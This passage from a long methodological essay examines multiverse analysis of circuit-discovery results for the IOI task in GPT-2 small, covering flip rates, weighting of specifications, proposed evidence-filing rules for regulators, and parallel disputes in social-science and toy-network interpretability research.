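| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual prompts | 70.9% |
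| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The choice of metric matters most, but two analysts who use the same one still report different statements 59.4% of the time. The seed, which selects the sample of sentences, makes almost no difference, so sampling noise isn't the main problem here. Noise in the data did account for much of the variation when Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits.

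Mahale is right that no single choice would solve the problem, but a regulator could prescribe several choices together, and their combined effect could differ from the sum of their separate effects. In a separate analysis of circuit size, 78.8% of the variance came from the interaction between the ablation and the counterfactual prompts, so an ablation's effect on size depends heavily on the prompts that supply the replacement values. If only one of the two is fixed, the other can still change the circuit, so fixing both might lower the flip rate by much more than the 3.0 and 2.2 percentage points from fixing each alone.

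The metric had the largest effect on the statements but accounted for only 0.7% of the variance in circuit size. A regulator would therefore start with the metric to get matching statements, and with the ablation and the prompts to get circuits of similar size.

### A rule for filing evidence

*Explanation Multiplicity* proposes that a provider may file a statement only if enough of the specification space agrees with it. The provider would:

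1. list the choices and the options a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option;
2. publish the code that turns a circuit into a statement;
3. run the specifications and calculate the modal share and the flip rate;
4. file the statement only if the modal share is at least 1 − *α*, where *α* is the tolerance;
5. report how many specifications produced no result under each option, and break the pooled figures down by group.

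Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require modal shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The IOI statement reached 41.1%. The vaguest statement had the highest share, at 72.9%, so no statement met even the 20% tolerance.

The main attraction is that a regulator wouldn't have to decide which analysis is correct. The provider would have to show how much the statement depends on the analysis choices, which most papers on circuits don't report. Even a failed test would produce useful information.

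A modal share can be high for bad reasons. If the code can produce only one statement, the share is always 100%. When Mahale drew random circuits of 1,000 connections or more, they all produced the same statement, so a provider could pass the test with circuits that explain nothing. The rule should therefore also require the statement to be more stable than it would be for random circuits of the same size. Mahale ran this comparison but did not make it a condition for filing.

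This rule also differs from the study's criterion for instability, which is a flip rate above 20%. If 84% of specifications gave one statement and 16% gave another, the flip rate would be about 27%. The result would count as unstable, but the modal share of 84% would be high enough to file the statement at the 20% tolerance. The 27% that remained after removing the influence of size therefore doesn't by itself show that a statement about layers would fail the filing rule.

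Everything else depends on the list of options. Requiring a citation for each option keeps a provider from inventing options, but the provider could still leave out those that give conflicting results and cite a good paper for every one that remains.

### What precedent can and can't justify

Precedent is a sensible source of options for a critique, as in the 2016 re-analysis of the fertility study. To learn what analysts might plausibly do with an ordinary library, it is reasonable to consider the options that library offers, including some that a specialist would advise against.

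It is a weaker reason to think that an option suits a particular claim, as several of Mahale's options show.

The code on AutoCircuit's *Mask gradient* page includes an objective based on the squared difference between the model's scores and the stored answers. According to Mahale, it crashed because the answers were whole numbers, presumably their positions in the model's vocabulary. If so, converting them to decimals would stop the crash but wouldn't make the objective meaningful, because the score for "Mary" has no reason to be close to an arbitrary index number. The option was public and documented, but nobody could have used it successfully on this task in that form.

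One of AutoCircuit's ablations averages activations over the clean prompts. This may be reasonable for other tasks, but Wang and colleagues had avoided it for IOI because the average retains information about the repetition that the circuit is supposed to detect.

**The combinations.** Each option has its own precedent, but most of the 15,840 combinations have presumably never appeared in a paper.

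The precedents also depend on the software. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a different library, includes thirteen discovery algorithms, seven of which its developers had tested only on GPT-2 and the IOI task. Someone who started with that library would have defined a different space, and probably found a different flip rate, even if the field's view of what is defensible stayed the same. Mahale's study also leaves out a method that AutoCircuit supports. Miller and colleagues used AutoCircuit to run ACDC, which removes connections one by one, while Mahale's objectives all score connections from slopes.

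### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A more basic problem is that two of the four metrics, *sufficiency* and *comprehensiveness*, may define different circuits. Sufficiency measures how well the circuit performs when everything else is ablated, while comprehensiveness measures how much performance the model loses when the circuit is ablated. Both have precedents, but Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that researchers can inflate both scores without changing the explanation.

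Miller and colleagues had already distinguished between ablating everything outside the circuit, which is meant to maintain performance, and ablating the circuit itself, which is meant to destroy it. A set of connections can do well on one test and badly on the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which many published circuits did not pass strict versions of both.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show why the two criteria can require different connections. They describe circuits in terms of logic gates. An AND gate works only if all its inputs are present, an OR gate works if any of them is, and an ADDER sums the contributions of its inputs. Their toy circuit has six connections:

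- A₁ and A₂ feed B₁, an AND gate.
- A₃ and A₄ feed B₂, an OR gate.
- B₁ and B₂ feed C, an ADDER connected to the output.

If an analyst wants the smallest circuit that reproduces the output, it must include both inputs to the AND gate but only one input to the OR gate, since the other is redundant. If the analyst instead wants the smallest set of connections whose removal destroys the output, it must include only one input to the AND gate, because B₁ fails without it, but both inputs to the OR gate. Both sets include the two connections into C.

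Each set therefore has five connections, four of them shared, so their Jaccard index is 4/6, or 0.67, even though the model is fully known and nobody has made a mistake. Larger gates produce larger differences. If ten connections feed an AND gate, sufficiency requires all ten, but comprehensiveness requires only one.

This matters for IOI because Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically connect backup paths, and the name movers have backups. The choice between sufficiency and comprehensiveness is therefore type N for any claim about "the" IOI circuit, so the two belong in separate analyses. A statement for the regulator would also need to specify whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour or whether the behaviour depends on it.

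Different metrics can't explain all of the disagreement, since the flip rate is still 59.4% among specifications that share a metric. But those specifications mix ablations and counterfactual prompts, which can also change the question being asked.

### Is 73% too high or too low?

If many of the options answer different questions, 73.2% overstates the uncertainty about any one of them. Auspurg makes this objection to the welfare regressions. Mahale instead calls the figure a lower bound, because the field's defensible choices extend beyond those in AutoCircuit, which doesn't include optimal ablation.

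Adding the missing option could raise or lower the flip rate, so the figure isn't a lower bound. In the ten-specification example, ten more results of "early" would lower the rate from 69% to 43%. In the study, the seven existing ablations produced an average of about 1,080 usable specifications each. If optimal ablation produced as many and they all gave the most common statement, the flip rate would fall to about 69%. If they all gave a statement that no other specification gave, it would rise to about 78%.

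Li and Janson have built a search algorithm that uses optimal ablation to find small circuits, so someone could run this test. Whoever runs it would also have to decide whether to keep the other seven ablations, which are inferior for some claims if Li and Janson are right.

Removing options wouldn't necessarily lower the flip rate either. The unsuitable specifications might agree with one another, in which case the remaining ones would look less stable. So the objection about different questions is a good reason to distrust 73.2% as a measure of uncertainty, but it doesn't establish the right figure.

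Much of the answer could come from results that Mahale has already stored. An analyst could state one question, choose the options that suit it without looking at the statements they produce, recalculate the flip rate, and then repeat this for other questions. For example, the question might be how well a circuit chooses the right name, given that a name is due. The analyst might fix the metric as the logit difference, the ablation as an average over counterfactual prompts, and those prompts as sentences with three different names. That would leave the six working objectives, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five seeds, giving 6 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 180 specifications before any losses.

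If the statements mostly agreed within each question but differed between questions, the high flip rate would come largely from mixing estimands. If they still disagreed within most questions, Mahale's more pessimistic reading would be right, whether or not 73.2% is a lower bound. The objectives and thresholds might also need separating, but the analyst could check whether they caused the remaining disagreement.

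Agreement still wouldn't show that the statements were correct. To check correctness, researchers could run the same grid on a small compiled model with a known circuit, like the one Miller and colleagues used. This could show whether suitable specifications give the right statement and the errors come from unsuitable ones.

Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m, a model from a different family, and recorded in advance what would count as success. It has 924 discovery runs and keeps every option except two of the five seeds. No revised version with the results had appeared by early December 2026. The replication will help show whether the instability is peculiar to GPT-2 small, but it can't easily separate the two explanations for the instability, because both imply a high flip rate when the mixture of options is the same.

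## What equal weighting of specifications does

The flip rate in *Explanation Multiplicity* counts every pair of specifications equally. Most other summaries of a multiverse, such as the median estimate or the share of significant results, also give each specification the same weight. This weighting is less neutral than it sounds because it usually weights the options unequally, and readers mostly want to know about options, for example whether zero and mean ablation agree.

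### Weights that nobody chose

Mahale's grid has 22 combinations of ablations and counterfactual prompts. Five of the seven ablations appear with all four sets of prompts. The other two, including zero ablation, appear once each because repeating them would only produce duplicates. Equal weighting therefore gives each of the five 4/22 of the weight (18%) and each of the other two 1/22 (5%).

Leaving out the duplicates was sensible, but nobody decided that resampling should have four times the weight of zero ablation. It has that weight only because it needs a second prompt. The weights also depend on whether the five kinds of average count as five options or as variants of one.

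| Kind of ablation | Combinations | Weight if every combination counts equally | Weight if every ablation counts equally | Weight if every kind counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages (five) | 17 | 77% | 71% | 33% |
| Resampling | 4 | 18% | 14% | 33% |
| Zero | 1 | 5% | 14% | 33% |

An analyst could defend any of the last three columns. The first of those three is the default, and the only one an analyst can end up using by accident.

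Regression multiverses have hidden weights too. In Ganslmeier and Vlandas's study of union density, each of 17 other variables could be included in the regression or left out, which gives 131,072 sets of controls. About 86% of those sets contain between six and 11 controls, because there are more ways to pick a medium-sized set. Fewer than 1% contain three or fewer, so a theory that calls for three controls has almost no influence on the result. Each variable also appears in exactly half of the sets, however good or bad the reasons for controlling for it. For the same reason, fatigue was in half of the regressions in the inflammation study, where Del Giudice and Gangestad showed that unjustified specifications can swamp the justified ones.

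### Specifications that produce no result

Even a balanced design can become unbalanced when some specifications fail. Mahale gave each of four metrics a quarter of the specifications, but in many specifications no circuit's score met the threshold.

| Metric | Share of the design | Specifications that gave a circuit | Share of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 25% | 3,947 of 3,960 | 52% |
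| KL divergence | 25% | 1,467 of 3,960 | 19% |
| Logit difference | 25% | 1,270 of 3,960 | 17% |
| Sufficiency | 25% | 877 of 3,960 | 12% |

Mahale had seen this imbalance in a small trial, disclosed it before fixing the plan, and chose to report it instead of adjusting for it. The disclosure was honest, but the lack of adjustment changes what the headline figures describe. More than half of the results come from a metric for how much the model loses without the circuit, and only an eighth come from the metric for how well the circuit works alone.

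The imbalance is worse for figures based on pairs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of specifications. For example, the flip rate among specifications with the same metric is 59.4%, but about 77% of those pairs are pairs of comprehensiveness specifications. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how often analysts would disagree if a regulator prescribed sufficiency.

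Dropping the failures also hides how common they were. If "no circuit" counted as a result, it would be the most common one, at 52% of the 15,840 specifications, and the leading statement's share would fall from 41% to 20%. Whether to count failures depends on the question. Failures don't contradict a statement about early layers, but a regulator would probably want to know that half of the defensible analyses supported no statement.

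### How pooling can reverse a comparison

To test whether the discovered circuits were more stable than chance, Mahale replaced them 1,000 times with random sets of connections of the same sizes. Statements from the discovered circuits disagreed in 73.2% of pairs, compared with 67.7% for the random sets, so circuit discovery looks less stable than picking connections at random.

The comparison reverses when both circuits in a pair have the same size. The second row of this table follows from the published counts and flip rates.

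| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 21% | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Different sizes | 79% | 85% | 74% |
| All | 100% | 73.2% | 67.7% |

Most pairs compare circuits of different sizes, so these pairs largely determine the pooled figure. Random circuits have an advantage in these comparisons that is unrelated to stability. A random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every head and MLP block in the model, so all such sets produce the same statement, whatever their size. Mahale therefore doesn't treat the pooled difference as a finding, and concludes from the same-size comparison that discovered circuits are more stable than random ones.

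That conclusion also depends on the weights. In the same-size figures, every pair has equal weight, and 89% of the pairs are at two of the ten sizes, 10 and 10,000 connections. If each size has equal weight instead, the average flip rate is 38.6% for the discovered circuits and 35.6% for the random ones, so the comparison reverses a second time.

Comparing the circuits size by size is more informative than averaging across sizes. The discovered circuits produced less disagreement than the random ones at every size from 10 to 200 connections, and more at every size from 500 to 2,000. At 5,000 and 10,000, neither kind produced any. Discovery is therefore clearly more stable than chance for small circuits, but the comparison is uninformative for large ones because random circuits of that size can hardly produce more than one statement.

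Circuit size distorted another of the study's pooled results. The statements disagreed in 73% of pairs, while the circuits gave different answers on only 40% of prompts, so the filings seemed to differ much more than the circuits behind them. This gap of 33 percentage points exceeded the minimum of 10 that Mahale had required. With size held fixed, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes, and at five of those six the circuits differed more than the filings.

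### Padding the space with near-duplicates

An analyst can exploit equal weighting by adding near-copies of a specification that supports the statement they want. Suppose seven of ten specifications support a statement, and a filing rule requires 80%. The analyst takes one of the seven and adds ten slight variations on it, such as averages over 900, 1,000 and 1,100 sentences. Now 17 of 20 specifications agree, or 85%, and the statement passes.

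Padding can also lower the share of specifications that agree. If nine of ten agree, a critic can reduce the share to 75% by adding two near-copies of the tenth.

All of the additions could be defensible. An analyst could probably find a citation for each, so requiring a precedent for every option wouldn't exclude them. Simonsohn and colleagues' definition of "reasonable" addresses this problem by requiring that specifications not be redundant, but someone still has to decide how similar two specifications must be before one is redundant.

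Short and colleagues point out that padding can happen unintentionally, when pipelines share an influential step and produce nearly the same processed data. Readers may then mistake the repeated results for evidence of robustness. They recommend measuring and reporting how similar the processed data sets are. Averaging highly correlated estimates reduces noise very little. If *n* estimates are equally precise and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, averaging them reduces noise only as much as averaging *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent estimates would. With a correlation of 0.9, the original specification and its ten variations reduce noise only as much as 1.1 independent estimates would.

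Analysts should look for duplicate specifications by comparing procedures, and keep repeated results unless the procedures were nearly the same. The 7,561 specifications in Mahale's study produced only 3,218 distinct circuits, but identical circuits can arise in two ways. Two thresholds may keep the same number of connections from one ranking, in which case the second adds nothing. Or two discovery methods may rank the connections separately and arrive at the same circuit. This is the kind of agreement a multiverse is supposed to detect, and counting each circuit once would hide it.

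### The illusion of probability

Even without padding, the share of specifications that support a result isn't the probability that the result is correct, because the specifications are not a random sample of all the reasonable ones and are not independent of one another. Hall, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports*, call the temptation to read the share as a probability the "illusion of probability". They reviewed 43 papers with multiverse analyses and found this reading in some reports. Histograms encourage it, because people are used to seeing probabilities drawn that way.

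Hall and colleagues recommend a *possibilistic* reading instead. A result that appears in the multiverse is a possible outcome of reasonable choices, and appearing often doesn't make it more likely to be right. To judge which result is more credible, readers have to examine the specifications behind each one.

Padding does not affect this reading, since ten copies of a result make it no more possible than one does. But rare results count as much as common ones. In the IOI study, all nine statements are possible, including "early layers, moderate", which came from only 36 of the 7,561 specifications. Adding options can also only widen the range of possible results, so a thorough analyst will tend to look less certain than a less thorough one.

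Bad options also distort the possibilistic reading more, since, as Rohrer and colleagues note, it makes sense only if every specification is justified. In the inflammation study, any effect from −0.16 to 0.25 would count as possible under the full multiverse, although the six specifications with the correct causal model all gave effects between 0.14 and 0.16. Rohrer and colleagues also find the reading unattractive in practice because journals reward papers that confirm something, and they don't much blame readers or authors for falling back on frequencies.

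Some displays make the distinction easier to keep. Short and colleagues mention Milliways, a tool that draws *probability boxes*, which show a range of probabilities instead of one. If one specification puts the probability of a negative effect at 2% and another puts it at 30%, a probability box shows that range, whereas averaging would give 16%, which neither specification supports.

Frequencies have one legitimate use, predicting what other analysts would report. The flip rate predicts how often two analysts would disagree if they picked specifications at random with equal probability, but real analysts don't choose this way. Suppose one ablation leads to the statement "early" and two others lead to "late". If analysts use all three equally often, two of them will disagree 44% of the time. If 90% use the first, the rate falls to 18%. A critique of current practice should therefore weight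 each option by how often analysts use it, which a survey of published papers could estimate.

Such weights don't show which option is right. A filing rule based on the modal share uses agreement as a reason to accept the statement, so it requires more than a prediction about analysts.

### Weighting families, or reporting them separately

The simplest correction gives each family of similar specifications the same total weight and divides that weight equally within the family. With *F* families, a specification in a family of *n* gets a weight of 1/(*Fn*). In the padded example, the original specification and its ten variations form one family of 11, and each of the other nine specifications is its own family. Seven of the ten families support the statement, so the share returns to 70%.

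This removes obvious padding, but the analyst now has to define the families. The five averages in the IOI study might be one family, or two if averaging at each word position differs enough from averaging over all positions. Splitting them would raise the total weight of averages from a third to a half. Small families are also a problem because a few combinations can get a large share of the weight. Zero ablation accounts for one of the 22 combinations in the IOI grid but would get a third of the weight.

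An analyst can avoid weights by reporting the groups separately, which is necessary anyway when options have different estimands. Separate reporting can also be much clearer, as it was for the ten sizes.

Reporting results separately by group works best when the groups are defined by the analyst's choices, such as the metric. Circuit size is an outcome of the analysis, so grouping by size puts together specifications that produced circuits of the same size for different reasons. The breakdown by size helped explain a misleading average, but it can't show what would happen if a regulator required one size, since analysts might then choose the other settings differently.

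### Weights from evidence about validity

Weighting specifications equally within a group still ignores differences in their quality. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that researchers may think some specifications deserve more weight than others. When Hall and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of no published multiverse that had weighted specifications unequally. Ganslmeier and Vlandas have since done so, but they weighted regressions by fit rather than validity.

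Weights can be based on reliability, measurement noise or performance on a simulation with a known answer. Effect size is not a suitable basis because, as Short and colleagues warn, bias can make an effect larger or more consistent.

Weighting can't fully correct for a bad measure, though. In the inflammation study, biomarkers with validities of 0.60 and 0.20 would give estimates of about 0.12 and 0.04 for a true effect of 0.20. Weighting the two estimates by validity gives 0.10, which is better than the unweighted average of 0.08 but worse than the 0.12 from dropping the second biomarker. When the evidence clearly favours one option, it is usually better to exclude the others. Weights make more sense when the options are all acceptable but differ somewhat in precision.

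A more ambitious approach weights each specification by the probability that it is true. *Weighting the Multiverse* (Young and Cumberworth, 2025) examines several ways of weighting models, using data on air pollution near schools and pupils' learning. It finds the approach harder than it sounds and recommends uniform weights, partly because testing robustness requires keeping the alternative models, which conflicts with selecting one and discarding the rest.

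*Bayesian model averaging* illustrates this tension. It gives specification *s* a weight proportional to P(data | *s*) × P(*s*), where the first factor measures how well the specification predicts the data and the second is its probability before seeing the data. Analysts often approximate the first factor using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit, penalises complexity and is lower for better models. If two regressions start out equally probable, the one whose BIC is higher by *d* gets e^(−*d*/2) times the weight of the other. With a difference of 10, the better regression gets more than 99% of the weight, so averaging the two is nearly the same as choosing the better one.

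The score measures fit, which can favour the wrong regressions, as it would with fatigue in the inflammation study. The averaging could then put nearly all the weight on the wrong causal model. It also doesn't prevent padding. If every specification starts with the same probability, eleven near-copies that fit equally well get eleven times the weight of a single copy.

Bayesian averaging also requires specifications that predict the same data. Two regressions with different outcome measures predict different data, and circuits found by zero ablation and by resampling have no natural likelihoods to compare. The method is therefore reasonable when a prediction problem has uncertainty about which controls to include, but it is hard to see how it would apply to most choices in circuit discovery.

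*Introducing RobustiPy* (Valdenegro Ibarra, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents software for regression multiverses that shows weighted and unweighted estimates together, without endorsing either, along with the models that score best on information criteria. Readers can compare the estimates to see whether the weights matter, but if the estimates differ, the comparison doesn't establish which to believe.

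### Multilevel models and the robustness radius

Rohrer and colleagues say in passing that the multiverse ultimately points towards some sort of multilevel model, without spelling one out. For a numerical result such as faithfulness, it might look like this:

result = overall average + effect of the ablation + effect of the metric + … + remainder

The model treats the effects of the different ablations as draws from a distribution and estimates how widely they vary. This largely corrects for padding. In a simple version with one level of families, the average result of a family with *n* members gets a weight proportional to 1/(*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*), where *τ*² is the variance between families of specifications and *σ*² is the variance within them. If *τ*² is 1 and *σ*² is 0.1, a family of 11 gets only 9% more weight than a family of one. If the families don't differ, *τ*² is 0 and the larger family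 gets 11 times the weight, but the weights then make little difference to the answer.

Such a model can also show which choices matter most. Mahale's analysis of circuit size split the variance in a similar way and found that most of it came from the interaction between ablations and counterfactual prompts, so a model without interactions could miss most of the variance.

A multilevel model assumes that the metrics are draws from a larger population, which they aren't really, and three or four metrics are too few to estimate the variance between them well. The model also doesn't identify which options are valid. If most of the families in the space contain the same mistake, the overall average will contain it too.

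Prallon's robustness radius needs no weights, because it uses the largest difference rather than an average. Let *θ*₀ be the estimand of the main specification and *θ*₁, …, *θ*ₘ those of the checks. The radius is the smallest *b* for which a statistical test does not reject the hypothesis that every |*θ*₀ − *θ*ⱼ| is at most *b*.

The radius depends on how correlated the estimates' sampling errors are. In one of Prallon's examples, the main estimate is 0, a single check gives 1.5, and both have a standard error of 1. If the errors are uncorrelated, the gap could easily be chance, and the radius is 0. With a correlation of 0.8, the radius is 0.36. It rises to 1.27 with a correlation of 0.99, because two estimates that share nearly all their noise shouldn't differ by 1.5 unless they estimate different quantities.

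Prallon also applied the radius to a study of American wages, which had found lower pay where managers had discretion over it. The main estimate was −0.077. Across alternative survey weights and definitions of discretion, the radius was 0.012, far too small to change the sign. Adding the other regressions from the study's main table, some of which lacked important controls and some of which had extra ones, raised the radius to 0.069. One distant specification can therefore determine the radius, as it can determine the range in a possibilistic reading. Near-copies of an agreeing specification do little to shrink the radius.

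Analysts can also game the radius by using noisy checks, which tend to shrink it because it is the lower end of a confidence interval for the largest difference. When Prallon simulated two uncorrelated estimates whose targets were 1.5 apart, the radius was 0 about 81% of the time. A radius of 0 may mean only that the checks were too imprecise to find a problem, so analysts should report the precision of each check alongside it.

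For interpretability, the radius might suit a comparison of faithfulness scores if the specifications share a scale and the analyst estimates the correlations by resampling the prompts for all of them together. It wouldn't work for statements such as "early layers" and "late layers", which have no numerical distance between them.

### The case for equal weights

Every alternative to equal weighting gives the analyst another decision, which can be abused. In the example where seven of ten specifications agree, giving those seven 1.8 times the weight of the others raises their share from 70% to 81%. An analyst who had seen the results could probably justify this, perhaps by citing a benchmark on which the seven score better. Equal weights rule this out and are easy to check. Readers who prefer other weights can apply their own if the analyst publishes every result.

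This is a good argument for equal weights once the list of specifications is fixed. It doesn't make the list neutral, because an analyst who can't change the weights can still add near-copies of a specification. Analysts also still have to judge which options deserve to count. Jessica Hullman warns against using a multiverse as a data-driven way to put off hard decisions, and weighting every specification equally can easily become that.

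Requiring a statement to pass in every group separately is one way to limit the abuse. A statement's overall support is a weighted average of its support in each group, so it lies between the lowest and highest group values. If a statement has at least 80% support under each of the four metrics, no weighting of the metrics can bring it below 80%. If it has 95% under three and 60% under the fourth, whether it passes depends on the weights, and the analyst should report that disagreement instead of an average.

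A test like this would be stricter than Mahale's filing rule, and the most common IOI statement would still fail. Its overall share was 41%, so its share under at least one metric must have been 41% or lower. An analyst could still pad a group with near-copies, so near-copies would still have to share a single vote. Groups with few surviving specifications would also need more runs before anyone could trust their shares.

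## Whether authors, reviewers or shared standards should set the space

Every weighting scheme starts from a list of specifications, which the study's authors usually draw up. They know the data and the question best, but they often have a result to defend. Reviewers, benchmark builders, independent analysts or regulators could draw up the list instead, or at least add to it.

### Two teams and the same teenagers

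Orben and Przybylski defined their own space of analysis choices in their 2019 study of adolescents and digital technology, which used two American surveys and a British one, with 355,358 respondents in total. *Improving Transparency*, Orben's thesis version of the study, reports that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Orben concludes that the effect is probably too small to justify a change in policy.

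Twenge and colleagues re-ran the analysis in 2022. They reproduced the original results with the original settings, so the dispute isn't about a calculation error. They then changed the space in four ways.

| Change | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Analyse social media and other activities separately, instead of pooling all screen time, including television | The question: is it about social media or screens in general? |
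| Analyse girls and boys separately | The question: whom is it about? |
| Remove possible mediators from the controls | The estimand: the total association, or only the part that doesn't pass through the mediators? |
| Count each well-being questionnaire equally | The weights: otherwise a questionnaire with many subscales dominates |

In the original study, the median standardised associations were between −0.01 and −0.04. For girls and social media, Twenge and colleagues found medians between −0.11 and −0.24. Squaring these figures suggests that social media use explains roughly 1% to 6% of the variation in girls' well-being. The teams also chose different behaviours for comparison. Orben and Przybylski noted that eating potatoes had a similar association with well-being, while Twenge and colleagues noted that binge drinking and hard drug use had weaker associations than social media did.

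Some of the trouble comes from the survey questions. One of the British survey's five technology measures was whether the teenager owned a computer. One of the American surveys asked about video games and social media in a single question, so analysts couldn't use it to separate the two. The British controls included how close teenagers were to their parents and how much time their main caregiver spent with them. If social media displaces family time, these two variables are mediators, and controlling for them removes part of what Twenge and colleagues wanted to measure. If teenagers from distant families turn to social media, the variables are confounders and belong in the regression. The analyses compare different teenagers at one point in time, so they can't show which is true.

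Both results can be right, because most of the four changes alter the question. The original space is a reasonable test of the claim that screen use in general is associated with unhappiness. For a policy on girls and social media, Twenge and colleagues' space is more relevant, whatever one thinks of their choice of controls. When Orben and Przybylski later re-analysed the British data, they also found a stronger negative association for girls (−0.069) than for boys (−0.037), though the association for girls was still much weaker than Twenge and colleagues had reported.

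### What preregistration fixes

Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan before they see the results. For a multiverse, Short and colleagues recommend registering the list of pipelines, the procedure that produced it, the reason for each decision and the planned summary. Registration stops authors from quietly dropping a pipeline that gives an unwelcome result, but they can still choose in advance the pipelines they expect to give the answer they want.

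Registering the space would not have settled the dispute about teenagers either, because each team could have registered its own space and reached the same conclusion it did.

Preregistration is also hard to verify when the data are public. Orben argues that researchers who use open surveys can't convincingly show that they hadn't already looked at the data, and presents specification curve analysis as an alternative. Both sides in this case had looked, since Twenge had published on the two American surveys and Orben had criticised one of those papers in a blog post. Short and colleagues reject the idea that a multiverse makes preregistration unnecessary, since an author can select a whole space after seeing results just as easily as a single regression.

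One compromise is to explore some of the data freely and preregister the analysis of the rest. Orben's thesis chapter *Discussion* describes a later specification curve study that separated exploratory from confirmatory tests. The study found only inconclusive evidence that using technology before bedtime is associated with lower well-being.

The same problem is worse in interpretability. Anyone can download GPT-2 small and try a hundred circuit-discovery settings before registering one, and the trial runs leave no record. But new data are easy to get. A researcher can develop the space on one model and register it for another that nobody has studied in this way, as Mahale did for the planned replication on Pythia-160m. Putting new names into the old sentence templates wouldn't be enough, because that would test only for sampling noise.

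### Three explanations of one small network

Critics can keep testing a paper for years after publication, and a dispute about a very small neural network suggests that this later testing matters more than peer review.

The network receives two reorderings of five items and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Five items can be reordered in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs, and researchers can run the network on all of them. It also has only one hidden layer, so it should be among the easiest networks to explain.

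*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that such networks use representation theory, a branch of mathematics that describes reorderings with matrices. In this account, the network turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and finds the reordering that matches the product. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda checked the account with ablations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the set-up but reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that test simple facts about the answer, such as whether the combined reordering sends item 1 to position 5. Each of the two inputs contributes a number to the neuron, and the numbers cancel out exactly when the fact is true. There are 25 such facts (five items and five positions), and together they identify any reordering. The "cosets" of the title are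 the sets of reorderings that a neuron treats alike.

Stander and colleagues then reviewed the evidence for the matrix account and found that the ablations, and a correlation between the network's outputs and certain properties of the matrices, fitted both explanations. They could not find the matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each "matrix" is +1 or −1. They also changed the network's neurons to output the absolute value of a negative sum instead of zero. This improved the network's answers, which the coset account gives reason to expect and the matrix account does not.

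Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) challenged this apparent support for cosets in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 networks on the same task and found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. They proposed a more detailed account and tested it in an unusual way, arguing that someone who really understands a network should be able to write a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy without trying every input.

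Wu and colleagues' program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time that trying everything took. The program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for all of them. Wu and colleagues don't treat this as a refutation of the coset account, because turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgement, and their own program also guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. They could often see why it failed, since many of those networks departed identifiably from their account.

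They also repeated Stander's interventions on a network where they knew the coset account couldn't be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. The interventions' success was therefore weak evidence for the coset account, though their failure could have counted strongly against it.

The two earlier papers used the same set-ups, but the teams differed in what they accepted as evidence that an explanation was complete. Wu and colleagues compared the two explanations directly and proved that a neuron which fits both descriptions must have the structure they had found. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) is therefore not quite right to describe the papers as partially correct but "incomparable" because of inconsistent methods.

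For a multiverse, this means that a critic's most useful contribution may be a new outcome measure, which varying the authors' own settings would not produce. This also took time. Both earlier papers passed peer review, and the third appeared 20 months after the first. Encouragement that not every critic gets may also have helped. Stander and colleagues thank Neel Nanda, a co-author of the paper they criticised, for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

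### Continuous review and revisable guidelines

Lan and colleagues want to make this kind of criticism routine. They note that replications, negative results and small objections often appear in forum comments or social media threads, where newcomers are unlikely to find them. For example, one forum comment reported that a different test of the IOI circuit recovered only a fraction of the original effect. They propose a public platform to complement peer review, which ends at publication. Researchers could post such results there and comment on any claim at any time.

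The platform would also produce guidelines. Someone might propose that every circuit study should run a particular test, and others would attach evidence for or against it. An auditor could read the arguments as well as the rule. If new evidence showed the test was flawed, the community would revise the guideline without waiting for an official new edition. A separate tool would record which claims depend on which assumptions and alert people who follow a claim when one of its assumptions fails.

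They stress that the guidelines should be minimal and should not become a checklist, because passing one can give a false sense of rigour. Their worked example shows how easily a checklist could go wrong. In it, a hospital uses a model to label patient descriptions as urgent or not, and researchers claim to have found the components responsible. The imaginary auditors reject the claim because the researchers measured success by the probability of "urgent" instead of the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent".

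Whether the auditors are right depends on how the hospital uses the model. Suppose that patching a component raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.30 to 0.60 and that of "non-urgent" from 0.10 to 0.20. "Urgent" is three times as likely as "non-urgent" both before and after patching, so the logit difference doesn't change. A rule requiring the logit difference works well if the software picks the more likely of the two labels, because patching doesn't change which one it picks. But if the software alerts a nurse whenever the probability of "urgent" passes 0.50, the rule is a bad one, because patching triggers the alert without changing the logit difference.

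Lan and colleagues' general procedure for auditing a patching study is more careful. Auditors check whether the metric fits the hypothesis and try other metrics, corrupted prompts, seeds and prompt distributions. This amounts to a small multiverse, but the procedure doesn't specify which alternatives are reasonable, so the auditors still have to set the space.

The authors answer several objections, including that it is too early for standards. They argue that the field will be harder to organise once it has grown, and they expect general techniques such as activation patching to outlast any particular tool. Their case is weakest on participation. Checking other people's work brings little prestige, and although they hope that public reviewing profiles will change this, they concede that the platform has no users yet. A guideline from a handful of enthusiasts would be a useful source of objections,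 but it would have little authority to exclude an option.

### What a shared benchmark fixes and hides

Mueller and colleagues took a stricter approach with their 2025 benchmark, MIB. Its part on circuits sets nearly everything except the discovery method:

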